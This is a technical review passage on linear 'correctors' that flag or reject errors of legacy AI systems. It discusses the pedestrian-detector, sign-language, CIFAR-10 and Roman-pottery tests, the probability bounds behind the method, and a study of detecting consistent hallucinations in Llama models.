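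No single dimension describes the photographs fully. As α approached 1, p should have fallen towards zero, but it levelled off. When the team inspected the photographs that were still inseparable at α = 0.99, they found two pairs of identical pictures under different names. After they corrected these labelling mistakes, p no longer levelled off, but its curve still differed from that of evenly spread points, probably because the photographs form clusters. The estimated dimension also depends on the formula used for comparison, and Grechuk and colleagues warn that if the exponent in a bound is wrong by a factor of two, the estimate will be wrong by the same factor.

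The face study compares ordinary photographs with one another and includes no AI errors, so it cannot show whether errors lie among correct cases. Engineers planning to use a corrector can adapt the test by building a discriminant for each known error and counting how many correct cases it flags. These cases should preferably have been recorded later than those used for centring and whitening.

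## How correctors performed in tests, and how the method was revised

In the one-trial paper, Gorban and colleagues tested correctors on real errors made by a pedestrian detector. The detector was a version of VGG-11, an eleven-layer image-recognition network, and they kept 10,000 pictures with pedestrians and 10,000 without for testing. The network searches a video frame by sliding a window over it at several scales and scoring each patch. The team picked out the false positives by hand.

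### One error, then twenty-five

The team first drew 25 false positives at random from the test pictures and built a separate corrector for each. Without whitening, a corrector discarded on average about 2,400 (2.1%) of the 114,000 pedestrians in the training data. With Fisher's discriminant on either 50 or 2,000 principal components, none of the 25 correctors discarded any pedestrians.

Each corrector was bound to flag its own error, so the number of correct pedestrian detections lost is more informative. It suggests that these 25 false positives did not lie deep among the real detections. However, the network already classified all of its training pictures correctly, and the features of those pictures may lie further from the errors than the features of pedestrians outside the training set.

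Removing 25 errors with a single discriminant was harder. It failed to separate them all on 50 components, but succeeded without losing a pedestrian once the team used more than 87. (The paper takes these errors from the training set, where it also reports that the network made none, so they probably came from the test pictures.)

### Street video

The team then tested correctors on three videos. They had filmed the first in Nottingham with an action camera, and in its 435 frames the network made 2,896 correct detections and 189 false ones. A Fisher corrector built on one false positive removed it without losing any correct detections. Fisher correctors built on more errors also removed more correct detections of pedestrians. A support vector machine removed 13 errors before it lost any correct detections, and its losses then grew more slowly. The advantage of Fisher's discriminant was that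 it removed many more false positives than the team had built it on.

For the other two videos, the paper reports only the support vector machine.

| Video | False positives, before and after | True positives, before and after | Pedestrians lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA (288 frames) | 31 → 0 | 490 → 489 | 0.03 |
| ETH Linthescher (1,208 frames) | 9 → 0 | 4,288 → 4,170 | 13 |

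The INRIA result is clearly good, but the ETH result would be a bad trade-off in a car. Only 0.2% of the network's detections on the ETH video were false before correction, and the corrector discarded 2.8% of the true detections to remove them.

Gorban and colleagues trained a new corrector for each video, which makes the drops to zero less impressive. They tuned the support vector machine until it separated all the errors they gave it, so if they gave it all 31 or all 9, the corrector was certain to remove them. They do not report how many they used. The losses among pedestrians are a fairer test, because the correct cases for training came from the network's original pictures, not the videos.

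The only evidence in these tests that a corrector catches new errors is that Fisher's discriminant removed extra false positives in the Nottingham video. But the corrector was built on that video, where one lamp post can cause a false detection in dozens of nearly identical frames. A stronger test would have been to run the same corrector on the other two videos.

The paper also does not compare the corrector with two obvious alternatives, a stricter score threshold and retraining the network on the errors. The network gives every patch a score, so engineers can remove some false positives by requiring a higher one. A stricter threshold might have removed the nine ETH errors while losing fewer than 118 pedestrians, or it might have lost more. The results show that one linear discriminant can remove chosen errors, often with few correct detections lost, but not whether it does so better than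 the alternatives.

False positives may also have been a smaller problem than missed pedestrians. Tyukin and colleagues used the same ETH video in their work on knowledge transfer and counted 8,435 complete pedestrians in it. If both papers use the same counting method, the network missed about 4,100 of them. The corrector could not recover any of these, and it caused the system to miss 118 more.

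### Learning from a larger system

Tyukin and colleagues tried to correct errors in which the system missed pedestrians. Their student was a linear classifier with 2,016 trainable parameters, small enough to run on a camera's own processor. Their teacher was ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million parameters.

The teacher's answers replaced labelling by hand, but the teacher needed 0.01 seconds per patch and each frame contained 400,000 patches, so checking a full frame would have taken over an hour. To find missed pedestrians, the team therefore lowered the student's detection threshold and had the teacher check only the patches that passed.

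The correctors clearly improved the student on both the Nottingham and the ETH video, although the team published curves instead of exact rates. Correcting the missed pedestrians also introduced new false positives. The team traced all of these to the teacher, which had accepted objects that resembled pedestrians and people of the wrong size for the patch. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, a 2018 review by the group, reports that the student also improved somewhat on errors the team had not corrected. The first version of the knowledge-transfer paper mentions no frames set aside for testing, so the gains may be smaller on other streets.

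### Errors the corrector had not seen

In 2018, the group tested correctors on a legacy AI system, a version of the Inception image network, that classified 82.4% of 10,000 new images of sign-language digits correctly. The group built the correctors from 80% of these images and tested them on the rest, which included 352 errors. On the images used for building, pairs of discriminants joined with "and" removed errors while affecting almost no correct decisions. On the held-out images, single discriminants came to perform as well as the pairs as the number of clusters grew, so part of the pairs' advantage came from overfitting to the errors used to build them.

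In that test, any discriminant could flag any case. In 2021 Gorban and colleagues replaced this with a *multi-corrector*, in which a dispatcher sends each case only to the discriminant for the nearest cluster. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on nine of the classes labelled 73% of new images correctly. A multi-corrector with ten clusters and 20 principal components flagged about 70% of the network's errors on new images and left about 70% of its correct decisions alone.

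At these rates, more than half of the corrector's flags would be wrong, because the network's correct decisions outnumber its errors. Among 9,000 test images, the network makes about 2,430 errors. The corrector would flag 1,700 of them, along with some 1,970 correct decisions. Automatically changing every flagged label would therefore spoil more correct labels than it could fix wrong ones. Withholding the flagged decisions works better, since about 86% of the remaining 5,330 would be right.

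The team also used a multi-corrector to teach the network the tenth class, trucks. Building it took 1.32 seconds on a laptop that had taken over ten hours to train the network. Adding clusters improved performance up to about ten clusters. With 300 clusters and 300 principal components, performance collapsed because each discriminant had 300 weights to fit from only about 170 images.

The separation theorems do not predict the multi-corrector's failure in dimension 300. At α = 0.8 and 99% probability, the excluded-volume theorem covers more than 10⁵⁹ cases in that dimension, but only 121 in dimension 20, where the multi-corrector worked well. The theorem assumes the data are already prepared, while engineers have to estimate means and covariances from however many cases they have. Gorban and colleagues attribute the success in dimension 20 to the cluster structure of the images. They do not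 propose multi-correctors as a replacement for deeper retraining.

### Rejecting a decision instead of changing it

*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* gives up the reliance on high dimension altogether. The corrector reduces each feature vector to a single score, and the guarantees depend only on how the scores are distributed. It works separately for each label that the legacy AI system can give:

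1. Engineers collect cases in which the system chose that label, and sort them into correct decisions and errors.
2. They choose a direction in the feature space along which correct decisions tend to score higher than errors. Fisher's discriminant is one way to find it.
3. They decide what share Δ of the known errors to catch, and set the cut-off so that this share scores at or below it.
4. The corrector accepts the label for a new case that scores above the cut-off. Otherwise it rejects the label, and the system abstains.

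Suppose engineers have M known errors for a label. The corrector then rejects a new error with a probability of at least

(Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²)),

for whichever ε between 0 and Δ makes this largest. The second factor comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a random sample can stray from its source. With at least that probability, the share of scores below any cut-off differs by no more than ε between the M known errors and errors in general. At least a share Δ − ε of all errors then lies below the chosen cut-off. A larger ε makes the second factor safer but gives up more of the first.

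If engineers set the cut-off to reject 90% of the known errors, the guaranteed rate is about 0.46 with 10 known errors, 0.73 with 100 and 0.84 with 1,000. With one known error, it stays below 0.1 at any cut-off. Because it makes weaker assumptions, the revised method needs dozens or hundreds of labelled errors, whereas the original was meant to work with one.

The bound is also conservative. If 100 known errors and a new one come independently from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when all are ranked by score, so it falls below the 90th known error with probability 90/101, or about 0.89.

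A corrector could reject most errors by rejecting nearly everything, so the paper also gives a bound on how often it accepts correct decisions. Engineers can calculate the bound on errors in advance from Δ and M, but to calculate the bound on correct decisions they must count how many known correct decisions score below the cut-off. Both bounds hold only if future cases come from the same source as the recorded ones and engineers choose the direction without using the cases that set the cut-off.

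### Broken pottery

The paper tests the method on a network that sorted photographs of broken pottery into five forms of Roman tableware. The network was right about 42% of the time overall. It recognised 95% of the fourth form but only 8% of the second, and it labelled 569 of the 887 test pictures as the fourth form, although only 182 showed it.

With the corrector, the system answered for only 157 of the 887 pictures, and 108 of those answers (69%) were right. The corrector withheld about 90% of the network's errors, but also about 70% of its correct decisions. An archaeologist would still have to classify the other 730 by hand. This may be worthwhile if a wrong label would do serious harm, though the main problem seems to be the network itself.

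The corrector also exceeded its guaranteed limits on two forms. It let through 58% of the errors on the third form, where the calculated limit was 39%, and 73% on the fifth, where the limit was 46%. The paper attributes this to the small number of errors in the test, 12 on the third form and 15 on the fifth. This is plausible for the third form, because even if the true rate were exactly at the limit, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 14% of the time. For the fifth form, it would occur only about 3% of the time.

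Another possible cause is that the team, short of labelled pictures, used the same ones to choose the directions and set the cut-offs. This breaks a condition of the theorem and tends to make old errors look easier to catch than new ones.

### Language models and confident errors

The group's later paper, *Coping with AI errors with provable guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024), extends the bounds to situations where some classes become more or less common over time. It also applies the idea to text, using a corrector to moderate a large language model's responses without retraining the model.

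Some language model errors are especially hard to detect because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) call these "stubborn hallucinations" in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*. To isolate these errors, they asked two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, each question five times and kept only the questions on which a model's answers agreed in meaning. They then tried to distinguish wrong answers from right ones using EigenScore and Effective Rank, two measures computed from the model's internal signals.

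They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so guessing scores 0.5. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the two measures scored 0.67 to 0.68 on all questions and 0.59 to 0.61 on the consistent answers. But on questions from Google searches, both measures scored higher on Llama-3-8B's consistent answers (0.76) than on all its answers.

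Liew and colleagues did better with a method that adds a little random noise to the question's internal representation. It then measures how much the noise changes the gradient, the direction in which training would adjust the model's weights. It scored 0.70 to 0.78 on consistent answers, but it needs access to the weights and takes more computation than reading internal signals.

The study does not test Gorban's theorems. EigenScore and Effective Rank summarise the internal signals with a fixed formula, whereas engineers build a corrector from labelled errors. A discriminant built that way might separate out confident errors that both scores miss.
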